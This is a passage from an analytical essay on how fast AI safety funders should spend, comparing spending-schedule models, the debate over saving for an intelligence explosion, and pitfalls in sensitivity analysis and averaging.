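In the model, the best rate of spending depends on the size of the fund. With ten times the money, the funder moves immediately to the steep part of the curve, and the discounted chance of success rises from 0.32 to 0.67. With a tenth of the money, the funder saves for longer before spending heavily, and the chance falls to 0.09. The collapse of FTX was therefore a reason to spend more slowly, and the new AI fortunes are a reason to spend faster.

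Whether the field now spends too slowly depends on which money counts. If a tenth of the $370 billion is meant for AI safety, the $1.85 billion that Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026 would be 5% of that tenth. If a third is meant for AI safety, they would be giving 1.5% of it. Both percentages are below nearly every figure in the table, but many of the new donors can't yet sell their shares.

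Berger's own funders are speeding up their giving. Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* (2026) that they are approaching a "spend-down rate". GiveWell, a charity evaluator they support, also cites their wish to spend their assets more quickly.

### When the best path is a bet

Cook and Corlouer looked for cases where the funder should act against their own forecast. In one, the funder's median forecast for AI arrival is 2030, but they should save for later. This happens when success is very unlikely if AI arrives immediately (0.1% in their example) but achievable after decades of saving. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much.

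Suppose AI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and otherwise arrives in 2045. The funder can either spend everything now, which raises the log-odds of success by 3 whichever date AI arrives, or wait until the money has quadrupled, which raises the log-odds by 6 but only if AI arrives in 2045.

| Chance of success with no spending | Expected gain from spending now | Expected gain from saving |
|---|---|---|
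| 0.1% | 1.9 percentage points | 11.5 percentage points |
| 10% | 59 percentage points | 35 percentage points |

The two rows use the same forecast but different starting chances of success. When the chance starts at 0.1%, spending now raises it only to 2%, whereas saving raises it to 29% if AI comes late. When it starts at 10%, spending now raises it to 69%, which leaves much less to gain by waiting.

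If the problem is so hard that the funder cannot afford to reach the steep part of the curve this century, this reason for saving disappears, and Cook and Corlouer find that the funder should spend at a steadier rate.

Heavy early spending makes sense despite a median arrival date of 2050 when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades fast or soon becomes expensive. The model's default inputs already lean toward these conditions. Influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies that safety people know may fall behind. Its price also rises as others compete for it: a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and is assumed to eventually buy 2% as much. When nobody can afford influence by 2050 and research is of little use without it, the funder has the best chance of helping if AI comes early.

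Cook and Corlouer wanted more work on this second bet because the chance to make it will pass. They thought betting on late arrival while expecting early arrival would usually be a mistake.

### Research by other people

The model includes only research that the funder pays for. Cook and Corlouer say this is probably its biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AI to come late. They reason that leaving out other people's research does no harm if there is little of it, and that the funder's schedule hardly matters if there is a lot.

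Most funders are probably somewhere in between. Most AI safety papers now come from outside the field's own organisations. This outside research would leave the world better prepared for a late arrival whatever the funder did, but it could favour either earlier or later spending. If the odds of success under late arrival were already good, more outside research would leave less for the funder to add, which favours spending early. If the odds were very poor, outside research might lift them onto the steep part of the curve, where the funder's savings would achieve more.

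Raising the discount rate can crudely approximate the chance that someone else solves the problem. It treats the solution as arriving without warning, when in reality the funder would see it coming and could change its plans.

A commenter made a related criticism of the assumption that there is a single funder. The commenter had modelled the same problem as a game between several funders and reached different conclusions. They thought the approach was sound for someone who controls the whole budget, but that anyone who controls only part of it has to consider how the others will respond. A small donor might hold back because a large one is about to spend, or give now to start projects that the large one will later support. Cook replied that the field's funders share a goal, so treating them as one works well enough.

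The same reader judged the numerical results unreliable because of mistakes in the model. One mistake concerned the "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows exactly when AI will arrive and can spend some of the remaining money. Cook and Corlouer expected money to buy little research in that period, so they lowered the exponent η from 0.3 to 0.05. But the effect of this change depends on the unit used to measure money. If the funder spends $100 million, research falls from 4.0 to 1.3 when the unit is a million dollars, but rises from 0.50 to 0.89 when the unit is a billion dollars.

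Cook pointed out that the main results leave out the fire alarm and use millions of dollars as their unit, so this error doesn't affect them. But the error makes the fire-alarm results hard to trust, and they also conflict with each other. In one test, adding an alarm raised the best rate of spending before the alarm, but Cook later wrote that leaving the alarm out would probably raise the rate.

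Another reader liked the idea of spending 35% more effectively, but thought that lowering the bar for grants far enough to do it would clearly be terrible, so something in the model had to be wrong. In the model, each extra dollar does a little less good than the last but never does harm. In practice, a funder who has run out of good proposals may pay for bad ones and get a reputation for waste. Cook and Corlouer noted that funders lacked staff to vet projects and that grants made now could create more places to spend money later. Their model can't represent this because it keeps η the same every year.

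The model has about 40 inputs. Cook chose their values, spending at least five minutes on each and sometimes no more. Cook later drew nearly all of them at random from ranges, and the best constant spending rate was then 4–6% of capital a year. A funder who could change the rate once, in 2030, did best with about 8% before and 6% after. Cook used few random samples and considered these figures preliminary, but they are well below the 12% for medium difficulty and a median arrival date of 2040. The safest conclusion is that 3% was too low in 2022, though estimates of the shortfall vary widely.

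### What a better forecast is worth

The gap between 35% and 5% suggests that a funder should work hard on the forecast before choosing a spending rate. Cook (2022) tested this in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* by comparing two timeline distributions, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder picks the best spending path for one distribution, then becomes convinced of the other and switches to the best path for that one. The value of the new forecast is the resulting increase in the chance of success, calculated under the new forecast.

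In the main model at medium difficulty, correcting a confident mistake about the arrival date raised the discounted chance of success by roughly 20–40% in relative terms, depending on whether the expected date was too early or too late. A 40% increase would take a 20% chance to 28%. Cook's post is inconsistent about which mistake is worse. According to its summary, people who wrongly expected late arrival gain more from the correction, but according to its analysis, people wrongly confident in early arrival have the most to gain.

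Changing the funder's probability for each distribution by less than ten percentage points brought little or no gain, and even a change from 40% to 60% made very little difference. This is expected near the best path, where small departures barely change the chance of success. For example, if the loss grew with the square of the error and a 100-point error caused a 40% loss, a ten-point error would cause a 0.4% loss.

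A funder should therefore care about evidence that could overturn their forecast, and needn't worry about whether the chance of early arrival is 45% or 50%. The same goes for people choosing how to spend their time. Cook thought research into timelines was most useful for people whose views could easily change.

Funders who are far from the best spending path under every plausible forecast are an exception. Cook believed the field was spending too little even if AI came in 2039. If so, spending more was right whichever forecast was correct.

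### Dickens's slower schedule

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens used a simpler model and found much lower spending rates. In his model, the funder decides once a decade how much to spend on research and invests the rest. Nobody knows how much research will be enough, and if the total falls short when AI arrives, everyone dies.

With a median arrival date of 2050, spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median one decade away, the funder spends 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year afterwards if AI still hasn't arrived. With a median a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

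Dickens's model points in the same direction as Cook and Corlouer's, but its spending rates are far lower, largely because its funder also wants money left over afterwards. If humanity survives, the funder gets a benefit equal to the logarithm of the remaining capital. In an earlier draft that counted only survival, the funder spent much more each decade, sometimes the entire fund.

Valuing leftover money with a logarithm brings back the problem of units. Spending half of a $4 billion fund lowers the logarithm by 8% if the unit is a million dollars, and by 50% if it is a billion, so the choice of unit changes how much survival is worth relative to money in Dickens's statement of the goal. The 3% and 5% are no more certain than Cook and Corlouer's figures, and Dickens thought it more likely than not that the best rate was above the field's actual rate.

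A reader asked whether the model could be applied to people instead of money, with recruiting and training treated as investment. Dickens tried this with a 20% yearly return on training and a median arrival date of 2050. In the resulting plan, all labour went into building capacity until 2050, and about 30% of each decade's labour went into research after that. He wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly. Cook and Corlouer found something similar in a second model, in which a field can "crunch" by using up people's time, skills and goodwill on immediate work. Crunching was heaviest after the most likely arrival date, because the field was growing faster than the probability of arrival was falling. One reader thought this result was odd enough to count against the model.

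Both results assume fast growth over a long period, so neither helps much if AI is likely within a few years. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) considers that case to decide how fast to give away his own savings. His rule is to give the same amount every year until AI transforms the world, after which he assumes that money no longer matters. If that were certain to happen in five years, he would give 20% of his starting wealth a year, and if it were certain to happen in ten, he would give 10%. If the two dates were equally likely, he would apply each plan to half the money, giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

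If the median arrival time is seven years, spending under the rule starts at about 20% of starting wealth a year and then declines. The rule needs no estimates of difficulty or influence, but it also doesn't account for marginal impact, so a funder who thinks a dollar does four times as much good if AI comes early would get the same schedule as one who thinks it does four times as much good if AI comes late.

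It also leaves out investment returns. Dickens expects about 5% a year after inflation and thinks including this would change little. A commenter thought funds betting on AI might return 50–100% a year. Over seven years, money grows 1.4-fold at 5% and 17-fold at 50%, so the assumed rate matters a great deal. Dickens answered that a few years of very high returns are no evidence that high returns will continue, because other investors have seen them too.

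### Saving for the intelligence explosion

The strongest recent case for waiting depends largely on high investment returns. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (July 2026), MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss whether large donors should hold most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100-fold by then, and that donors could spend huge sums quickly by hiring AI.

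This plan doesn't depend on AI coming late, because the donor waits for an event instead of a date. But it works only if money can still help once the event has begun. The closest thing in the older models is Cook and Corlouer's fire alarm. In that model, the funder could use only a tenth of the money in six months, with poor returns. Cook has since guessed that capital will probably be useless after superintelligence, which favours giving faster. A reader of an older essay, *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don’t give now*, raised the same doubt, saying the donor must be able to use the larger sum well enough to make up for the missed opportunities.

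Carol N (2026) responded to MacAskill on behalf of the funding platform Manifund in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the post, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund favoured giving 30–50% by then, or roughly 9–15% of today's budget per year.

Its main objection is that other donors' money is invested in AI too. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion now and supply half of the year's philanthropy, or wait for it to become $10 billion. By then, the $100 billion a year that new donors might give would also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, so the donor's share would have fallen from 50% to 1%.

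If impact is proportional to that share, waiting is much worse than spending now. But that assumes logarithmic returns, and MacAskill and Davidson expect AI labour to make it much easier to use large sums. If γ is again the rate at which returns diminish, waiting multiplies the donor's impact by 10 × 500^(−γ), so it increases impact only if γ is below 0.37. Evidence from human research suggests that γ is about 0.7 or more, so the case for waiting depends on AI changing how research works as well as making investors rich.

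Some of the disagreement is about what the money is for. A commenter quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that after the intelligence explosion, either humanity would have lost or funding would be abundant. Carol N replied that MacAskill sees enormous differences in value among the futures in which humanity survives. A donor who mainly wants to improve those futures has more reason to wait than one who wants to prevent an AI takeover.

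MacAskill and Davidson also consider reasons against waiting. Donors' values may change, and learning to give well may take real-world experience that AI labour cannot speed up. They think the case for saving is much weaker for small donors.

Several arguments about small donors strongly favour giving now. *We need unhobbled donors* (May 2026) argues that new organisations need years to earn trust, and that the biggest funders will at first choose among existing organisations. A small early grant could therefore determine where much larger sums go later. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), the author planned to give more that year because money from Anthropic's employees might soon make each dollar less valuable.

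Large funders can plan for more than one forecast. Coefficient Giving set up a team in 2025 to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across arrival dates.

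## Which inputs decide the result, and how well are they known?

A funder's schedule, a student's choice of degree and the field's division of labour can all depend on a guessed impact multiplier. The guess must be more accurate when a small change in it would change the advice. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 estimates are useful for checking this because he published the range of his colleagues' answers as well as the medians.

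His first model, which treats other people's work as fixed, makes work on AI that arrives by 2035 (early-world work) 3.3 times as valuable as work on AI that arrives between 2035 and 2085 (late-world work). His second, in which all growth comes from past work, makes it 0.66 times as valuable. The table shows the results of replacing one median at a time with the lowest and highest estimates anyone gave. Results above 1 favour early-world work (below 1, late-world work).

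| Input changed | Range of estimates | First model (3.3 at the medians) | Second model (0.66 at the medians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early relative to late | 0.17–1.7 | 2.6–25.5 | 0.51–5.1 |
| Relevance of today's work, early relative to late | 0.5–3 | 1.1–6.6 | not used |
| Total resources, late relative to early | 1.4–30 | 0.46–9.9 | not used |
| Past work, late relative to early | 1–10 | not used | 0.22–2.2 |

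In the first model, only the resources estimate can reverse the answer. Early-world work remains the better choice as long as the later problem will receive at least three times the resources, and four of the five colleagues expected five times or more. In the second model, the answer would reverse either if the chance of early arrival were 25% or if the late problem had already received 4.5 times as much work as the early one.

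The probability estimates are the most out of date. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 63% chance that AI matches top experts by January 2033, which makes the probability ratio at least 1.7. A ratio of 1.7 was the highest of the eight answers in 2015, and at that value both models favour early-world work.

### Several inputs at once

The most common way to test a model is to change one input at a time. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of how analysts test their valuations of flexible investments, the crucial limitation of this method is that it misses joint effects. For example, suppose today's work is half as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and the late problem gets five times the resources. Either change alone leaves early-world work ahead in the first model, at 1.1 or 1.65, but both together give 0.55, which puts late-world work ahead.

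In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), Saltelli and colleagues picture three inputs as the dimensions of a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre reaches the cube's faces but never its corners. Cotton-Barratt's first model gives 0.12 when all three inputs are set to their lowest estimates and 153 when all three are set to their highest, which are two opposite corners. The second model's results range from 0.17 to 17.

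Those extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because few people would hold the most extreme view on every input. A fairer test pairs each of the five relevance estimates with each of the five resources estimates. At the median probability ratio, 19 of the 25 pairs favour early-world work. The count is 17 at the lowest ratio and 25 at the highest. In the second model, two of the five estimates of past work favour early-world work at the median or lowest probability ratio, and all five do at the highest.

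With three inputs, whose ranges form a cube, anyone can check the corners by hand, where every input is at its highest or lowest value. Larger models are harder to check, because changing one input at a time never leaves the sphere that just fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of a three-dimensional cube but only 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one. Cook and Corlouer's spending model has about 40 inputs, so Cook's later runs, which drew nearly all of them at random, test it much better than changing one input at a time.

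### Why an average ratio misleads

A planner who is unsure of total resources, r, has to average 1/r rather than r, because an extra unit of resources achieves less when r is higher, just as a dollar buys less when prices are higher. A commenter on *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*, a post about confusing these two kinds of average, gave an example with mosquito nets. One charity buys nets for $1 each. Another will pay either $0.50 or $1.50, with equal probability. The average price is the same, but a $100 donation buys 100 nets through the first charity and an average of 133 through the second, because the lower price buys 100 more nets than the $1 price would, while the higher price buys only about 33 fewer.

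Suppose the total resources r for a problem are equally likely to be 1 or 100. The average of r is 50.5, whose reciprocal is about 0.02, but the average of 1/r is (1 + 0.01)/2, or about 0.5. A planner who used the average of r would undervalue an extra unit of work by a factor of about 25.

The average of 1/r is never smaller than 1 divided by the average of r, and the gap grows with the uncertainty. A result called Kantorovich's inequality, which the mathematician John D. Cook (2020) explains in *Expected value of X and 1/X*, limits the gap. If r lies between m and M, the two figures differ by at most a factor of

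((m + M) / 2)² / (m × M).

This gives a limit of 25.5 for a hundredfold range, so the example above is the worst case for its range. For a tenfold range, the limit is 3. People are usually less sure about resources decades from now than about resources in the next few years, so the mistake usually makes late-world work look less valuable than it is.

People who estimate costs and benefits for a living make similar mistakes. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* describes a $10,000 project that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. Over many such projects, each life saved costs $100. But averaging the cost per life across the three cases gives about $3,400, because the case with one life saved costs $10,000 per life. The post lists three published estimates with this problem. The two ways of averaging gave 54 and 31 in one, 19 and 12 in another, and differed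 by about a factor of ten in the third. The post's first recommendation was also wrong for a donor with a fixed budget, and its author corrected it after readers objected.

Averaging the final ratio can also mislead. Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that early-world work is worth 10 and late-world work 1, or the reverse. The early-to-late ratio is then either 10 or 0.1, and its average of 5.05 seems to favour early-world work strongly. But the late-to-early ratio also averages 5.05. Both kinds of work have an expected value of 5.5, so they are equally good. This is why Cotton-Barratt specified that the ratio of expectations matters, rather than the expectation of the ratio.

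His published estimates don't contain enough information to apply that rule. The five resources estimates are ratios, r(L)/r(S), and how to average them depends on what the five people disagreed about. If they agreed on the early total and disagreed only on the late one, the correct average is 4.6, and the first model's result falls from 3.3 to 1.5. If they agreed on the late total and disagreed only on the early one, the average is 13.3 and the result is 4.4. In the first case, the lowest estimate, 1.4, supplies about two thirds of the average of 1/r for the late world, so a colleague who doubted that the field would grow affects the result far more than the median suggests.

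### The same test for 2027 and 2035

Few decisions now turn on whether AI arrives before or after 2035. For a more current test, suppose AI will arrive either at the end of 2027 or at the end of 2035. As a starting point, assume that:

- the late world gets 4.5 times the total resources, as it would if annual giving stayed at its 2026 level
- today's work is 1.5 times as relevant in the early world
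- returns are logarithmic (γ = 1)
- the outcome is equally open to influence in both worlds
- a future without AI takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the late world, as Taylor estimated

The impact multiplier is then 4.5 × 1.5 / 1.29 = 5.2, and early-world work breaks even at a 16% probability of arrival in 2027. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Values tried | Impact multiplier | Break-even probability of early arrival |
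|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, late relative to early | 1.5 to 13 | 1.7 to 15 | 36% to 6% |
| Relevance, early relative to late | 0.5 to 3 | 1.7 to 10.5 | 36% to 9% |
| Rate of diminishing returns, γ | 0.7 to 1.25 | 3.3 to 7.6 | 23% to 12% |
| Chance of success, early and late | 5% and 50%, to 50% and 72% | 1.0 to 6.5 | 50% to 13% |
| Value of the future, late relative to early | 1.54 to 1 | 4.4 to 6.8 | 19% to 13% |

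The resources figure is 1.5 if the imminent arrival of AI makes giving jump to $10 billion in 2027, and 13 if giving grows 25% a year after 2026. The relevance figures are from 2015 and were about a much longer gap between dates, so the true range is probably narrower. The higher pair of success rates comes from the Metaculus forecasts of risk, and the lower pair reflects the view that there is almost no hope of success if AI arrives early.

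That view lowers the multiplier more than any other single change. Resources and relevance come next, and the value of the future matters least. At every value in the table, a planner would choose early-world work if they put the chance of arrival in 2027 above 50%, and late-world work if they put it below 6%. The multiplier estimates matter most to people between those thresholds, such as Greenblatt, who in April gave full automation of AI research a 26% chance by the end of 2028.

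### Inputs that move together

One cause can change several of the inputs that the table treats as separate. Suppose the early world has a 5% chance of success, and giving jumps to $10 billion in 2027. Combining the pessimistic values from two rows (1.5 for resources, and success rates of 5% and 50%) gives a multiplier of 0.33, so early arrival would need a probability of 75% for early-world work to break even. But the jump triples the early world's total resources. If the odds of success rise in proportion to resources, the early world's chance of success goes from 5% to about 14%, where effort makes more difference. The multiplier is then 0.82, and the break-even probability is 55%. The 0.33 figure includes the new money's effect on neglectedness but not its effect on the odds of success.

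Arrival dates and the speed of later progress may also be linked. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), 17% of all simulations had very fast progress after AI could automate coding, compared with 35% of those that reached a "superhuman coder" in 2027. Progress counted as very fast if, once AI research was fully automated, better research judgement alone would make each doubling of AI's boost to research take less than 70% as long as the one before. The link arose because some of the model's parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder milestone, and because the forecasters assumed that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in research judgement.

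Part of the link is therefore an assumption. Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, wasn't sure it was right. If AI comes late, companies will have far more computing power by then, and progress might be extremely fast once they find a method that works.

If the link is real, multiplying separate averages gives the wrong answer. Suppose that in the early world there is a 35% chance of very fast progress, which leaves time for only 1 unit of safety work and makes each unit a fifth as useful. Otherwise the field does 4 units of fully useful work. The average of 1/r is 0.51 and the average usefulness is 0.72, so their product is 0.37. But the high value of 1/r and the low usefulness occur together. Working out each case before averaging gives

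0.35 × 0.2 / 1 + 0.65 × 1 / 4 = 0.23.

The product of the averages is almost 60% too high. If fast progress made safety work more useful instead, the product would be too low.

Forecasts of risk by arrival date also combine the effects of several causes. Metaculus forecasters expect much less risk if AI arrives in 2040–59 than in 2025–29. The difference may come partly from extra years of safety work, partly from slower progress after automation, and partly from different AI designs. A planner who uses the 2025–29 forecast as the early world's risk, and then lowers that world's chance of success because progress will be fast, has probably counted fast progress twice.

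Even Cotton-Barratt's short formula can count one effect twice. His resource totals are supposed to give less weight to badly aimed work. Suppose a colleague expected the late world to get ten times as many researcher-years, but forgot that half of them would be only a tenth as useful. The correct resources factor would be 5.5, not 10, and the first model would give 1.8. The colleague would have counted bad aim against late-world work once in the relevance factor, and again by leaving the badly aimed work at full weight in the total, which makes the late problem look more crowded.

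### Where the numbers come from

Delaney notes that the probability of different arrival dates has received far more attention than how much impact people can have at each one. Forecasters can check predicted dates against events. The AI Futures Project did this for *AI 2027* and found that AI had progressed at 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. But nobody will ever observe the impact multiplier for a given date, because even after AI arrives, people will see only one outcome and won't know how one more year of work would have changed it.

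The 2015 multiplier rests on five guesses for each of its two inputs, made without discussion, so people could not copy each other. Cotton-Barratt published the two lists separately, so nobody can calculate what any one person's answers implied. But if the same five people answered both questions and all accepted the median probability ratio, three or four of them must have favoured early-world work in the first model, however their answers are paired.

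Forethought calls its note on the value of the future rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. Taylor and MacAskill's estimates of the value of a future without takeover differ almost fivefold if AI comes in 2027, but the ratios between their 2035 and 2027 estimates are close. A ratio can be more reliable than the estimates behind it, because an error that changes both estimates by the same factor cancels out. But the two worked together, so their ratios may be close because they share the same mistakes.

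Levin's leverage figures, 3 before 2029 and a third after 2036, are based on an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, which asked "a slightly different question". *Timelines to what?* doesn't give the wording, the number of respondents or how much they disagreed. The answers also predate the steep rise in Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants. Levin thought the arguments for higher and lower ratios were about equally good. Halving the 3 would reduce the leverage-weighted share of the years before 2029 from 44% to 28%, and doubling it would raise the share to 61%.

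Resources are easier to measure. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) provides the counts of full-time staff for 2022 and 2025. One reader thought it missed dozens of organisations, and the author agreed to add those the reader had listed. An undercount affects the multiplier only if the proportion missed changes over time. If the true figures were twice as high in both years, the growth rate would be the same. A more serious limitation is that the model requires total resources by a future deadline, weighted by relevance, and a count of past staff is only a starting point for estimating that total.

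### How much should a rough estimate count?

Even careful forecasts of arrival dates have changed because of errors in the models. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project made its median forecast for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later. Improvements to the model caused more of this change than new evidence about AI. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI systems would speed up research.

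Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, forecast 2030 rather than the old model's median of December 2028 because he expected unknown mistakes. He later judged 2030 the better forecast. With the new model, he moved the median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for the same reason.

In July 2026 the group used three methods to estimate when AI would automate coding, based on the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three and fed them into the same larger model. They acknowledged they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

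The calculations of marginal impact have had far less scrutiny, so a planner might treat their results as weak evidence and move them towards a prior guess. Suppose the prior guess is a multiplier of 1, and the planner weights it equally with the 2015 result of 15. Errors in a product of several factors tend to multiply, so the planner should average the two on a logarithmic scale, which gives the square root of 15, or about 3.9. This is below the 2015 break-even multiplier of 4.5, so the planner would now slightly favour late-world work.

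Early-world work would stay ahead only if the early world received at least 56% of the weight. But a starting guess of 1 may be too low, because a shorter deadline is a reason to expect less total work. With a starting guess of 2 and equal weights, the multiplier would be 5.5, and early-world work would come out ahead. Kwa's argument that most problems' tractability lies within a hundredfold range helps somewhat in choosing the starting guess, since it makes enormous differences between the two worlds unlikely. However, it is too imprecise to distinguish a multiplier of 2 from one of 5.

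A better survey could reduce this uncertainty cheaply. It would ask each person to estimate total resources in the early and late worlds separately, with a range for each, so that readers could average 1/r correctly. It would also ask for separate answers under fast and slow progress, so that inputs that vary together stay together, and the published results would include each person's full set of answers.
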